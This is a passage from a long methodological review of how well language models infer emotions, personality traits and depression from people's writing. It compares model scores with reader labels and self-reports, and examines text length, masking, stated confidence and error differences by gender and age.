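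Other labels in this research can misstate or omit what a text is about. The Reddit test labelled a post as being about depression if its author had put it in the depression forum, even if most of it described loneliness. A crisis counsellor may record the most urgent issue and leave out another that the person also discussed. In both cases, a model's correct reading of the text can be scored as wrong.

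A fairer check would have experts rate a random sample of people, including those the model classified correctly, without seeing the label or the prediction. Researchers could then compare both the questionnaire and the model with the experts' independent ratings. The experts would need enough information about each person, preferably from an interview, because with only a transcript they would lack the same information the model lacked.

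## Agreement with human readers

Human readers who see only the text have the same evidence about the writer as the model does. Their judgements are a natural standard for what a text expresses, but readers can all be wrong about what the writer is like. If a miserable person writes a cheerful message, the readers and the model may all correctly call the message cheerful and still learn little about the writer.

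### What a text expresses and what its author feels

*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) distinguishes the emotion an author experiences, the emotion the text expresses and the emotion readers perceive in the author. Most emotion datasets are meant to capture the expressed emotion. Researchers often have outside readers label it, because asking the authors takes longer and costs more. But readers are poor at working out what authors privately felt. Those from an author's own social group do better.

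In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in customer-service chats labelled their own emotions, and three outside annotators labelled the same messages. Agreement between the participants and the annotators averaged only .21 on Krippendorff's alpha. Annotators sometimes saw desire where the participant had reported feeling neutral, or saw no emotion where the participant had reported annoyance.

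The annotators' labels and the customers' own can differ and both be right, since an annoyed customer can write a polite message. A company needs the annotators' labels to check the tone of its chats and the customers' own to learn how they felt. The two sets of labels probably differ more for personality, because a trait is a tendency over years and a text may only show how someone behaved on one afternoon.

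### Sentiment and emotion in 12 languages

Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, compared three GPT models with human annotators on nearly 48,000 tweets, headlines and Reddit comments in 12 languages, eight of them African. The models labelled sentiment, emotions such as anger and joy, offensiveness, and moral foundations (basic moral concerns such as care and loyalty). All three models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, have since been replaced.

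The prompts were short, such as a question about whether a text was positive, neutral or negative, with an instruction to answer only with a number. Across languages and constructs, the average F1 rose from .571 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to .653 for GPT-4 Turbo. On English sentiment, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best (.685, against .615 for GPT-4 Turbo), because the newer models more often rated tweets as positive or negative when people had rated them neutral.

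Annotators had rated 213 news headlines for sentiment and four emotions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the rank correlations between their ratings and each method's scores. The dictionaries were LIWC for sentiment and a similar word list for emotions.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | .74 | .75 | .77 | .30 |
| Anger | .64 | .69 | .64 | .22 |
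| Fear | .56 | .66 | .59 | .29 |
| Joy | .64 | .70 | .70 | .30 |
| Sadness | .56 | .67 | .64 | .30 |

These correlations show that GPT models' ratings of headlines are much closer to human ratings than dictionary scores are, but not that dictionaries are worse at measuring what a writer is like. Rathje and colleagues point out that LIWC's developers did not necessarily design it to match annotators' ratings, and that other researchers have validated it against people's behaviour and self-reports.

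Results were weaker for rarer languages and vaguer constructs. GPT-4 Turbo averaged .600 on sentiment in the African languages, compared with .720 for models trained on labelled tweets. It scored only .448 in Tsonga, which has about seven million speakers. Accuracy was about .90 or higher for each moral foundation, but mostly because few comments expressed any given one. GPT-4's F1 was .534 for care and .192 for purity.

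For tweets, Rathje and colleagues asked GPT which emotion "best represents the mental state of the person writing", but they scored its answers against readers' labels, which reflect how a tweet came across rather than what its author felt. They acknowledge that they did not show that GPT can detect what a person is feeling.

### Where newer models stand

Current models agree with human labels about as well as models trained for the task, at least on average. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna social-media texts in five languages and asked whether each expressed joy, sadness, anger or fear. Its macro F1 averaged .706 over ten test sets. A smaller language model they trained separately on each dataset averaged .717, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had removed texts with more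 than one of the four emotions, so the remaining cases were comparatively clear.

Each model beat the other by a wide margin on some datasets, which the averages don't show. On a set of German Reddit posts, GPT-6 Luna scored .854 and the trained model .712. On GoEmotions, a large collection of English Reddit comments, GPT-6 Luna scored .563 and the trained model .778. A model trained on a dataset learns that dataset's labelling habits along with the emotions, which may explain part of the trained model's lead on GoEmotions. When the researchers tested the trained model on datasets it hadn't been trained on, its score fell by 16 points on average. A score for agreement with human readers therefore partly measures agreement with one team's readers and their instructions.

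People don't always match such labels either. In *HUME* (2025), human annotators averaged 79.1 and GPT-5 78.9 on the same seven tasks. On one English sentiment task, GPT-5 scored 100 and the humans 77.5, but on the sentiment of tweets, GPT-5 scored 68.9 and the humans 84.4. On English emotions, the humans scored only 45.8 and GPT-5 37.5. Judging by the scores, each task seems to have used fewer than 50 texts, so the individual gaps are imprecise. Still, the human score of 45.8 suggests that a model's low score can be due as much to the labels as to the model.

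Scores still differ between languages. In *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), GPT-4o scored .759 on emotions in English, but .587 in Japanese and .583 in Chinese. In *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025), it scored 75.6 out of 100 on the sentiment of Amharic tweets but 46.5 on Tsonga tweets. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on Tsonga (55.9) but scored 49.3 on Twi. Both models are now old, so these results may understate what current ones can do.

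In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used Reddit users' own words for their feelings as the standard. They collected 33,679 posts in which people named a feeling, then hid that word and had 14 language models, including GPT-4o, fill it in. In one post, the hidden word was "afraid". The writer had got a film role with no acting experience and feared that the director would find out.

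The models rarely produced the exact word, which was hard to do with 251 possible emotions. The researchers therefore also broke each word down into basic emotions, such as joy and fear, to give credit for near-synonyms. Some models identified the basic emotions behind a word they had missed, but matching what people said they felt remained difficult.

### Four letters from 155 Czech writers

Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?*, compared personality ratings from a model, human readers and the writers themselves. The researchers chose 155 participants to resemble the Czech population in gender, age and education. Each participant wrote four letters of about 190 words: a job application, an invitation from a holiday, a complaint to the authorities and an apology to someone close. Participants also completed a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, and someone who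 knew them well filled it in about them.

Two readers with university degrees, a woman of 65 and a man of 35, learned about the five traits and rated each letter. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rated the same letters on the same scales. The researchers used four Czech prompts, which varied in whether they described the trait and whether the task came before or after the letter, and averaged five runs of each.

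Derner and colleagues report that ChatGPT showed a positivity bias, a tendency to give socially desirable scores. When the prompt began with a trait description and ended with the letter, ChatGPT rated 87 per cent of the letters by extraverts as high in extraversion, but none of the 168 letters by introverts as low. It also recognised high neuroticism in only 6 per cent of the letters by people who reported it, compared with 60 and 41 per cent for the two human readers.

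The positivity bias varied by trait. ChatGPT's average extraversion ratings were higher than the self-reports with all four prompts (2.65 to 2.90 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.19). Its averages for agreeableness were within about 0.1 of the self-reports, and with three of the four prompts it rated people as less open than they rated themselves. GPT-4o erred in the negative direction when it overestimated neuroticism in Piastra and Catellani's student essayists, so a correction for excessive positivity that worked on the Czech letters would have increased that error.

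ChatGPT's ratings were closer to the self-reports than the readers' ratings were on most measures of error. For agreeableness, its best prompt had a root mean square error of .94, compared with 1.03 for people who knew the writers and 1.26 and 1.35 for the readers. But most participants considered themselves agreeable, and giving everyone a 3 would have produced an even lower error of about .87.

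The correlations were less encouraging. With all four letters pooled, ChatGPT's correlations with self-report ranged from −.01 to .16 across traits and prompts, and the readers' from .00 to .15. The model and the readers were about equally bad at telling which writers were more extraverted, whereas ratings of extraversion by someone close to the writer correlated .70 with self-report.

ChatGPT and the two readers may have judged accurately how outgoing a letter sounded, even though that depended more on the assignment than on the writer's personality. A job application has to sound confident and an apology has to sound sorry, whoever writes it. Two readers are too few to represent human readers in general.

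### Gratitude read as narcissism

A model can also find a trait in a passage that most people would interpret differently. *PsyTEx* (Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an essay that ChatGPT rated high in narcissism although its true score was low. ChatGPT based its rating on a sentence that a human reader might take as gratitude. This is a single illustrative essay, so it can't show how often models and people disagree.

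Other examples suggest that such errors arise when ChatGPT finds a passage on the right subject but misjudges the direction or strength of the evidence. It listed a passage about feeling deeply for a grieving father under "lack of empathy", even though it correctly explained that the passage showed empathy. It also took a writer's statement that preventing eating disorders was "my calling" as a sign of grandiosity.

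Bhandarkar and colleagues then tested whether the passages that models pick out help them label essays for personality. They had GPT-4o and four smaller open models label more than 2,400 student essays as high or low on each Big Five trait and mark passages as relevant to the trait. The researchers deleted the passages each model had marked and had it label the remaining text.

GPT-4o was right 57 per cent of the time on average, both before and after the marked passages were deleted, but its answers changed a great deal. On openness, it originally labelled 89 per cent of the open writers "high", along with 80 per cent of the others. Without the passages, it gave that label to 46 and 25 per cent. Bhandarkar and colleagues conclude that the models' ratings are often close to random, but this pattern suggests more specifically that GPT-4o relied on the passages and that they contained little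 information about how the writers had scored.

### Why a model can match readers better than self-report

Egon Brunswik's lens model separates how well a cue indicates a quality from how much a judge relies on it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies the model to telling human writing from AI writing. People tend to take first-person pronouns and references to personal experience as signs of a human author, although these cues are not valid. Readers who rely on the same invalid cue will agree with each other even when they are wrong.

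A language model learns from text that people wrote, including many descriptions of how outgoing, anxious or arrogant people talk. It can therefore pick up the cues that readers use, whether or not those cues are valid. Self-reports are harder to predict because they also draw on what the writer knows but left out of the text.

Suppose a model's scores correlate .80 with the average of a panel of readers, and the panel's ratings correlate .25 with self-report. If the model has picked up nothing about the writers' self-reports beyond what the readers noticed, its expected correlation with self-report is .80 × .25, or .20. Without that assumption, the two known correlations, a and b, limit the third only to the range

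a × b ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²)).

Here the range is −.38 to .78. Even excellent agreement with readers is therefore very weak evidence of agreement with self-report unless the readers' ratings closely match self-report.

Published results are consistent with this. Harbison and Goel (2026) report in *LEX-EC* that models in earlier personality research agreed less with self-reports than with individual human ratings. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, the combined scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro correlated only .18 to .31 with Facebook users' self-reports, even after a correction for error in the questionnaire. These correlations are far lower than those for headlines, but a headline's tone is also much easier to judge than a user's personality.

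Models and human readers may agree because they share stereotypes, which can be partly accurate. Harbison and Goel had models label graduate students as high or low in extraversion from introductions the students had posted on a course forum. When the researchers masked words about topics and demographics, the labels became less closely related to the students' own questionnaire answers, so the masked words apparently carried some real information. But even a cue that works on average leads to wrong judgments about people who don't fit it, such as a shy student who plays a team sport.

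Agreement among models can reflect shared stereotypes as well as good reading. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), language models generally agreed with each other about a writer's emotions more than human annotators did. The models may have read more carefully, or they may have learned the same associations from similar training data. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) proposes that different systems converge in how they represent personality, but its evidence comes from one small model, so this remains a hypothesis.

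Better evidence has to come from outside the text. The experts who preferred GPT-5.2's scores for the call-centre workers were also judging from text, so their preference is evidence only about what the workers expressed. Friends, such as those who rated 68 Facebook users in another study, can also use what they know about the person.

### Biases that labellers share

Researchers often validate a model by comparing its scores with the labels that human readers give to a sample of texts. This can't reveal a bias that the readers share with the model. Suppose two groups of writers are equally angry on average, but readers rate group B as angrier because its style is blunter. A model that has learned the same bias would agree with the readers more closely than an otherwise identical model that hasn't.

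| Average anger (1 to 5) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| What the writers felt | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Readers' labels | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| First model's scores | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Second model's scores | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| First model's signed error against the labels | 0 | 0 |
| Second model's signed error against the labels | 0 | −1.0 |

The first model overestimates group B's anger by a full point, but the validation sample shows no error for either group because the labels have the same bias. The second model rates both groups accurately, so it appears to underestimate group B when compared with those labels. A researcher who picks the model that agrees best with the labels will therefore pick the biased one.

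Adding more labellers of the same kind won't help, because a larger panel would only place group B at 3.0 more precisely. Reporting results separately by group isn't enough either, because the first model has zero error against the labels in both groups. Correlations within each group also miss the problem, because a uniform shift doesn't change them.

Researchers can look for such a bias by having members of both groups label the same texts. If the two sets of labels differ, at least one is inaccurate, but the comparison can't show which. If they match, the annotators may still share a misperception, because people can absorb stereotypes about their own group. The check also requires demographic information about the annotators. Rathje and colleagues lacked detailed information of this kind, which made it difficult to examine whether GPT's ratings were closer to some annotators' judgements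 than to others'.

Comparing ratings with writers' own reports or clinical interviews can reveal an error that every reader makes, although these sources have faults too. Whether the extra point for group B is an error depends on the purpose. A rating of 3.0 is appropriate for predicting how these readers will react to a message, but not for estimating how angry its writer was.

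## How the kind and amount of text change the scores

Agreement between a model's ratings and people's self-reports can fall by about three quarters when only the text changes and the scoring instruction stays the same. In a 2024 experiment, people chatted with one of three versions of GPT-4, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. One version was instructed to draw out information about personality, one talked more like an acquaintance, and one acted as an ordinary helpful assistant. GPT-4 then rated each person's personality from the conversation, using the same rating prompt in all three cases.

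| Chatbot's role | Average correlation with self-report | Range across traits |
|---|---|---|
| Draw out personality | .44 | .25 to .64 |
| Acquaintance | .22 | .07 to .37 |
| Assistant | .12 | .00 to .21 |

Each average combines two groups of roughly 90 to 100 people, so the figures for single traits are rough. With the first chatbot, for example, agreeableness correlated .47 in one group and .25 in the other, a gap that chance could explain. The fall from .44 to .12 is too large to be due to chance.

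The probing chatbot's lead probably resembles the criterion contamination described earlier. A person who tells a chatbot "I'm quite shy" will probably say the same on a questionnaire, so the model only has to repeat it. Depression research shows a similar pattern. In a study cited by Li and colleagues, 963 patients wrote in detail about their depression, and GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated .70 with the PHQ-9. In Li and colleagues' own study, which used life-history interviews, the correlation was about .54.

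People in the assistant group were chatting because researchers had asked them to, and might reveal more when they need help with something real. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained an older language model, RoBERTa, on them, so their results are not zero-shot. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports accuracy of up to 61 per cent, with better results for longer histories. The trained model did best on agreeableness and emotional stability and did poorly on conscientiousness. The assistant group in the 2024 experiment showed the same pattern, with average correlations of .20 for agreeableness, .16 for neuroticism and .03 for conscientiousness. This may be because requests to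 an assistant show how politely or anxiously people ask, but not whether they complete their tasks.

### From a status update to an essay

Harbison and Goel compared three lengths of text in *LEX-EC*. Five models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled each writer high or low on the Big Five. Each model used two prompts, one basic and one that told it to rely on writing style and word choice. This gave 50 combinations of model, prompt and trait for each kind of text.

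| Text | Writers | Average words | Statistically significant correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Facebook status | 164 | 17 | 4 of 50 |
| Student's forum introduction | 226 | 89 | 7 of 50 |
| Stream-of-consciousness essay | 226 | 672 | 34 of 50 |

Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 50, so the models extracted almost no information from a single status update. All seven significant results from the introductions were for extraversion.

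The texts differed in kind as well as length, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from length. The course forum's icebreaker template asked students about their hobbies, among other things, which invites evidence of extraversion. The models also had little chance to distinguish between students on some traits, because about 90 per cent of the students were labelled "high" for openness and 87 per cent for agreeableness.

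The effect of the amount of text is easier to isolate when the people stay the same. Piastra and Catellani gave GPT-4o up to 100 Twitter messages per person, then progressively fewer. As the number fell, the correlations between its ratings and self-reports moved toward zero for all five traits.

Zhu and colleagues cut the Kent State interviews to their first 100 or 1,000 words and scored them with a small OpenAI model. With 100 words, most correlations were below .06. With 1,000 words, they rose as high as .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness, and the full interviews did no better. The test changes content as well as length, because the first 100 words rarely reach the later questions about coping with difficulty.

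Scores based on many short texts can correlate more strongly with self-report than scores based on one. The correlations for single Facebook updates in *LEX-EC* average about .05, which corresponds to roughly .08 between numerical scores. Peters and Matz obtained .29 from 200 updates per person. The earlier formula for averaging several models also works for averaging several texts. Suppose the score from one update correlates .08 with self-report, and the scores from two updates by the same person also correlate .08 with each other. Averaging 10 updates would then give a correlation of .19 and averaging 100 would give .27, but adding more could never raise it above .28. Most of the gain comes from the first few dozen updates. The same arithmetic applies to the one-minute diaries.

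### Longer texts can raise the score itself

The amount of text can also change the level of a score. Lin found that models flagged talkative people for depression more often than their questionnaire answers would predict. This excess correlated with the amount of speech at .25 in one set of interviews and .26 in a second. A person who talks longer has more chances to mention a bad night or a lost appetite. The correlation alone can't rule out that talkative people also have distress the questionnaire missed.

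In the Kent State interviews, too, the distribution of ratings changed with text length for all five traits. The average size of the errors mostly grew as the text got longer, although the correlations were higher than with 100 words. A model that sees very little text may give more moderate scores, which are rarely far wrong but barely distinguish people from one another.

Researchers who compare people with very different amounts of text risk measuring talkativeness. They can check for this by correlating the scores with word count or by scoring an equal amount of text from everyone.

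### Masking what people wrote about

Harbison and Goel tested what kind of evidence the models needed by hiding most of the content of each text and repeating the ratings. They kept function words such as "I", "the" and "not", punctuation, emoji, and words for emotions and ways of thinking. They replaced everything else with underscores, including numbers, which might reveal an age. In one essay, "as happy as possible" became "_ happy as _". About 70 per cent of the words remained in the essays, and about 60 per cent in the shorter texts.

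The largest test used all 2,468 essays, which GPT-5.4 mini labelled under the prompt about writing style.

| Trait | Correlation, full essay | Correlation, masked essay |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .17 | .16 |
| Conscientiousness | .22 | .12 |
| Extraversion | .19 | .15 |
| Agreeableness | .15 | .15 |
| Neuroticism | .12 | .08 |

On average, nearly four fifths of the correlation remained. The correlation for agreeableness did not fall, while the one for conscientiousness fell by almost half, perhaps because people show conscientiousness mainly in what they write about, such as deadlines and unfinished work.

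In the student introductions, masking removed most of the evidence of extraversion. The number of significant correlations fell from seven of ten to two, and GPT-4o mini's correlation fell from .23 to .06. All ten results come from the same 226 students, so they aren't independent. GPT-4o's few significant results on Facebook updates also disappeared, but a masked update had only ten words left.

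When a correlation survives masking, the remaining words are enough to produce it, but the model may not have relied on them when given the full text. It may have used the hobbies when they were visible and the emotional language only when the hobbies were masked.

A fall is also ambiguous, because the hidden words may have contained the evidence or the gaps may have made the text hard for the model to interpret. Masking the same number of randomly chosen words would help separate these explanations, because it does similar damage to the text without targeting particular content.

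This design also cannot separate the effects of topic and demographic hints, because it hides both at once. "I organise the neighbourhood football league" is direct evidence of sociability, while "I'm a 24-year-old man" invites a stereotype. If hiding both lowers the correlation, the model could have been using either. The remaining words also mix style with emotion, and may still hint at the writer's gender or age. Masking one category at a time would be more informative. To test the effect of a demographic hint directly, researchers have to change only that hint.

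Asking the models for reasons doesn't establish how they choose their labels. Under a basic prompt, half of GPT-4o mini's explanations for its extraversion labels referred to topics or demographics. Under the prompt about writing style, 32 per cent still did, even though the instruction excluded topics. With the basic prompt, sport and fitness came up 14 times when the model was right to label someone extraverted and 14 times when it was wrong. The explanations may also not reflect how the model produced the labels.

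Lin went further and deleted everything the patients said, leaving only the interviewers' words. The typical model still identified depression slightly better than chance (an AUC of .59, where chance is .50). Interviewers ask different follow-up questions when someone reports a problem, so their questions can reveal the patient's answers. Scoring only a person's own words is therefore the better way to measure what those words convey.

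### The limit set by the text

If two people write exactly the same thing and describe themselves differently on the questionnaire, no prompt can produce the right score for both. More generally, the highest possible correlation between a score and self-report is

√(share of the variation in self-reports that the text can predict).

If status updates could predict 20 per cent of the variation in extraversion, even a perfect reader's correlation would stop at .45.

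Hong and colleagues make this argument in *The signal is the ceiling*, using the baseball surveys described earlier. One fan wrote about an exciting win and a "VERY unpleasant experience" with a vendor. GPT-4.1 predicted a rating of 4, but the fan had given 8. The comment didn't show how much each event had affected the rating. Predictions were within one point for 93 per cent of fans who gave a 10 but only 34 per cent of those who gave a 6, whose comments more often mixed praise and complaints.

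Hong and colleagues attribute the errors partly to missing information and partly to models giving complaints too much weight. They think models learn this tendency from online reviews, and a prompt can partly correct it. In 86 per cent of the errors of two points or more, the model's score was too low.

The principle is sound, but the study doesn't establish where the limit lies. The two prompts and three related models reached similar results, but they may share the same weakness. Counting predictions as successful when they fall within one point of the fan's rating also makes some comments look easier to read than others. Fans who wrote only positive things presumably gave mostly high ratings, which are easy to guess. Answering 9 every time would have been within one point for 65 per cent of fans, compared with 69 per cent for the best prompt. The predictions did rank fans well, with a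 rank correlation of .82.

Some of the error was also consistent enough to correct without new information. When the model predicted a rating between 4 and 8, fans' actual ratings averaged 0.7 to 2.2 points higher. The text can therefore support more accurate scores than the model's raw ones.

For personality, the student essays allow a rough check because several teams have scored them. In Piastra and Catellani's study, GPT-4o's numerical scores correlated .27 with self-report on average. GPT-5.4 mini's high-or-low labels had an average correlation of .17, which corresponds to about .26 between numerical scores if both sets of labels split evenly. The newer model, with a different prompt, therefore extracted about as much information. Piastra and Catellani also cite two meta-analyses of computer methods for judging personality from language, which found average correlations of .26 to .30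 and .29 to .40. The upper figures suggest that some texts contain somewhat more information about personality than zero-shot models have extracted from these essays.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A model that could recognise when a text offers little evidence might warn its users. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right. Piastra and Catellani asked GPT-4o to add a confidence score from 0 to 1 to each trait estimate.

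| Trait | Essays: correlation | Essays: confidence | Tweets: correlation | Tweets: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .27 | .73 | .10 | .80 |
| Neuroticism | .29 | .82 | .27 | .70 |
| Agreeableness | .24 | .66 | .11 | .66 |
| Conscientiousness | .28 | .68 | .22 | .66 |
| Openness | .25 | .71 | −.03 | .79 |

Average confidence was .72 for both kinds of text, even though the average correlation for tweets was half that for essays. On tweets, GPT-4o gave its highest confidence to extraversion and openness, the two traits with the lowest correlations. When the researchers cut the number of tweets, confidence fell somewhat but stayed fairly high even where the correlation was close to zero.

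Comparing correlations across traits is an imperfect test, because they also depend on the questionnaire and on how much people in a sample differ. The Twitter users had answered only two items per trait. But the essays gave the same result within each trait. GPT-4o reported more confidence when it gave higher scores, and those confident scores were slightly less accurate. It may have taken a visible sign of a trait as conclusive evidence of the person's overall level.

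The question was vague because it isn't clear how close a trait score must be to count as right. A prompt could instead ask how likely the score is to fall within half a point of the person's questionnaire result. Researchers could then check the answers.

Confidence labels were more useful in the baseball surveys. The best combination of prompt and model was within one point for 75 per cent of its high-confidence predictions and 45 per cent of its medium-confidence ones. Hong and colleagues think the label reflects how clearly a comment supports a single rating. A fan can state an overall verdict outright, whereas few people say how open they are. The figures imply that about four fifths of the predictions had high confidence, so discarding the rest would raise agreement only modestly, from 69 to 75 per cent. Some of that gain may come from keeping the cheerful comments, whose ratings are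 easy to guess.

### When a rater should decline to score

A middle score is a poor substitute for declining to rate someone, because it could also mean that the person is average. Models also seem to avoid middle scores. GPT-4o tended not to choose 0, the midpoint of Piastra and Catellani's scale. In the Kent State interviews, models chose the middle score, 3, less often than people did, even though the prompt allowed it for unclear cases. A separate answer for insufficient evidence would distinguish unclear cases from average ones. Harbison and Goel's prompt about writing style required a label even when the evidence was insufficient, so their results can't show whether the models would have declined.

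Since GPT-4o's stated confidence didn't show which texts had too little information, researchers have to decide how much text is enough. The most direct method is to score people with known questionnaire results at several text lengths and find the length at which the two sets of scores correlate well enough to be useful. On the evidence so far, a single status update and the first 100 words of an interview are both below any sensible minimum. The minimum should also depend on the trait. A history of routine requests to a chatbot might support a cautious estimate of agreeableness but be almost useless for estimating conscientiousness.

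A correlation of .27 narrows the likely range of a person's questionnaire score by only about 4 per cent, compared with knowing just the group's average and spread. A correlation this size can be enough for research on groups, but even a full essay is too little text for a decision about one person.

Disagreement between models may also indicate that a result is less reliable. Lin used 40 people with known depression scores to adjust the models' cut-offs, then tested the system on the other 149. The system gave a result only when at least 80 per cent of the model configurations agreed, which happened for 71 per cent of the people. The majority verdict was right for 86 per cent of those who received a result, compared with 78 per cent when the system had to judge everyone.

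Most of this improvement came from leaving out difficult cases. A single configuration was right for 83 per cent of the people who remained. The rule kept 82 of the 104 people below the questionnaire's threshold for depression, but only 24 of the 45 above it. Among the people it kept, the majority verdict still missed 44 per cent of those above the threshold. A service that declines to score someone should therefore refer that person for a human assessment and never record the missing score as a negative result.

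## Differences in error by gender, age and race among real writers

A model that does reasonably well on average may still make larger errors for some groups, or consistently score them too high or too low. Researchers usually look for such differences by having the model score texts by real writers, dividing the writers by gender, age or race, and comparing the model's errors across the groups.

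### Three ways in which errors can differ

Comparing signed error shows whether a model scores one group too high or too low relative to another. Comparing absolute error shows which group's scores are further from the reference in either direction. Comparing within-group correlations shows whether the model ranks people more accurately within one group than within another. A model can perform equally well for both groups on any two of these measures and still perform better for one group on the third.

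Suppose groups A and B have the same distribution of self-reported conscientiousness, and a model's scores correlate .40 with self-report in each group. The model's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, but group B's average is half a standard deviation lower. If an employer invites everyone who scores at least one standard deviation above group A's average, 15.9 per cent of group A and 6.7 per cent of group B will qualify, even though the two groups describe themselves identically and the model ranks people equally well within each group.

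| Cut-off, in standard deviations above group A's average | Group A passing | Group B passing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 3.7 |

The ratio grows as the cut-off becomes stricter, so the same shift harms group B more when an employer picks a few people than when it rejects the bottom half. If the scores measured depression and a clinic called in everyone above the cut-off, members of group B would miss out on care.

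The shift barely changes the pooled correlation, which would be .39 instead of .40 with equal numbers in the two groups. A researcher who reports only the pooled correlation, or even a separate correlation for each group, could easily overlook a shift that more than halves group B's chance of an interview.

Signed and absolute error can also rank two groups differently. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example, although it compares languages, not groups of writers. GPT-4o classified the severity of people's depression in English and in Chinese. Its mean signed error was smaller in Chinese (0.21, against 0.29 in English), but its mean absolute error was slightly larger (0.78, against 0.77). GPT-4o underestimated severity more often in Chinese, which cancelled more of its overestimates in the signed mean. Qwen3 showed the same pattern.

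### Men and women on Facebook

Peters and Matz compared errors by gender and age among the 1,000 Facebook users whose status updates they had scored. The users' average age was 24, and 63 per cent were women. The models were the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. However, few later studies have examined group differences in personality ratings as closely.

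GPT-4's scores correlated with self-reports at .31 on average, ranging from .26 for conscientiousness to .33 for openness. GPT-3.5's averaged .27. GPT-4's correlations were higher on all five traits, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A model that earlier researchers trained on the same kind of Facebook data averaged .37.

For 68 of the users, a Facebook friend had also filled in a ten-item questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings correlated .30 with the users' self-reports on average and .28 with GPT-4's scores. Peters and Matz conclude that the models were about as accurate as human observers. But with 68 people, a correlation of .30 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly .07 to .50, so either the models or the friends could be much more accurate than the other. On conscientiousness, the models' scores agreed more with the friends' ratings than either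 did with the users' self-reports. The models and the friends may have relied on the same outward signs, such as posts about work, which the users gave less weight when judging themselves.

The gender gaps in the models' scores looked quite different from those in the questionnaires. Peters and Matz report these gaps as t statistics, which depend on sample size. Multiplying each t statistic by √(1/631 + 1/369), for 631 women and 369 men, converts it into a gap in standard deviations.

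| Trait | Women's lead in self-report | Women's lead in GPT-3.5's scores | Women's lead in GPT-4's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Neuroticism | 0.43 | not significant | not significant |
| Extraversion | not significant | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | not significant | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Openness | not significant | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The gender gap in agreeableness was about six times as large in both models' scores as in the self-reports. Each gap is in standard deviations of its own measure, so part of the increase could arise because the model scores vary less than the self-reports. But a weak measure should normally shrink a gap between groups. If gender affected a model's scores only through self-reported agreeableness, the gap in the scores would be about the gap in the self-reports multiplied by the correlation between the two measures. For GPT-4,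 that is 0.15 × .32, or 0.05 standard deviations. The actual gap was almost twenty times as large, so something about women's posts other than their self-reported agreeableness must have raised the scores.

The same calculation makes the missing gap in neuroticism less surprising. With a correlation of .29, GPT-4 should have shown a gap of about 0.12, which a sample of this size would detect only about half the time. GPT-4 may have been too inaccurate to reproduce a real difference between the groups, rather than biased on neuroticism.

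### Why the errors were larger for men

Peters and Matz also conclude that the ratings were less accurate for men. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both made larger absolute errors for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and GPT-3.5 did so on openness as well. On extraversion, however, GPT-4 made larger errors for women.

This pattern follows from two simple errors, one in the average score for everyone and one in the gap between women's and men's scores. It could arise even if the models interpreted men's posts as well as women's.

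| Trait | GPT-4's scores overall | GPT-4's scores for women, relative to men | Larger absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Too low | Too high | Men |
| Conscientiousness | Too low | Too high | Men |
| Neuroticism | Too high | Too low | Men |
| Extraversion | Too high | Too high | Women |

GPT-4 tended to score agreeableness too low and extraversion too high. The extra points it gave women on both traits therefore moved their average agreeableness score closer to their self-reports, but moved their extraversion scores further away.

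Adding a constant to every score can change which group has the larger absolute error. Suppose a model underestimates men's agreeableness by an average of 0.5 points and women's by 0.2, so its errors are larger for men. If a researcher adds 0.5 to every score to offset the underestimation, men's scores become right on average and women's become 0.3 too high. The errors are now larger for women, even though the model hasn't changed. A report that a model is "less accurate" for one group should therefore give the signed errors as well.

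### Younger and older users

Peters and Matz split the users at the median age. The average user was 24, so most of the "older" half were probably still in their twenties or thirties, and the results provide almost no evidence about people of 60 or 70.

GPT-3.5 made larger absolute errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness, and smaller ones on agreeableness. GPT-4's errors did not differ significantly by age on any trait. According to the paper's summary, predictions were more accurate for younger people on several traits, but this finding comes entirely from GPT-3.5.

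Some age gaps in the scores remained. Older users rated themselves as more open than younger users did, while GPT-3.5 rated them as less open. *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?* (Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate experiment by Ji and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 also rated older people low on openness more often. GPT-4 showed no significant gap in openness. But both models rated older users as more agreeable, although the self-reports showed no significant difference.

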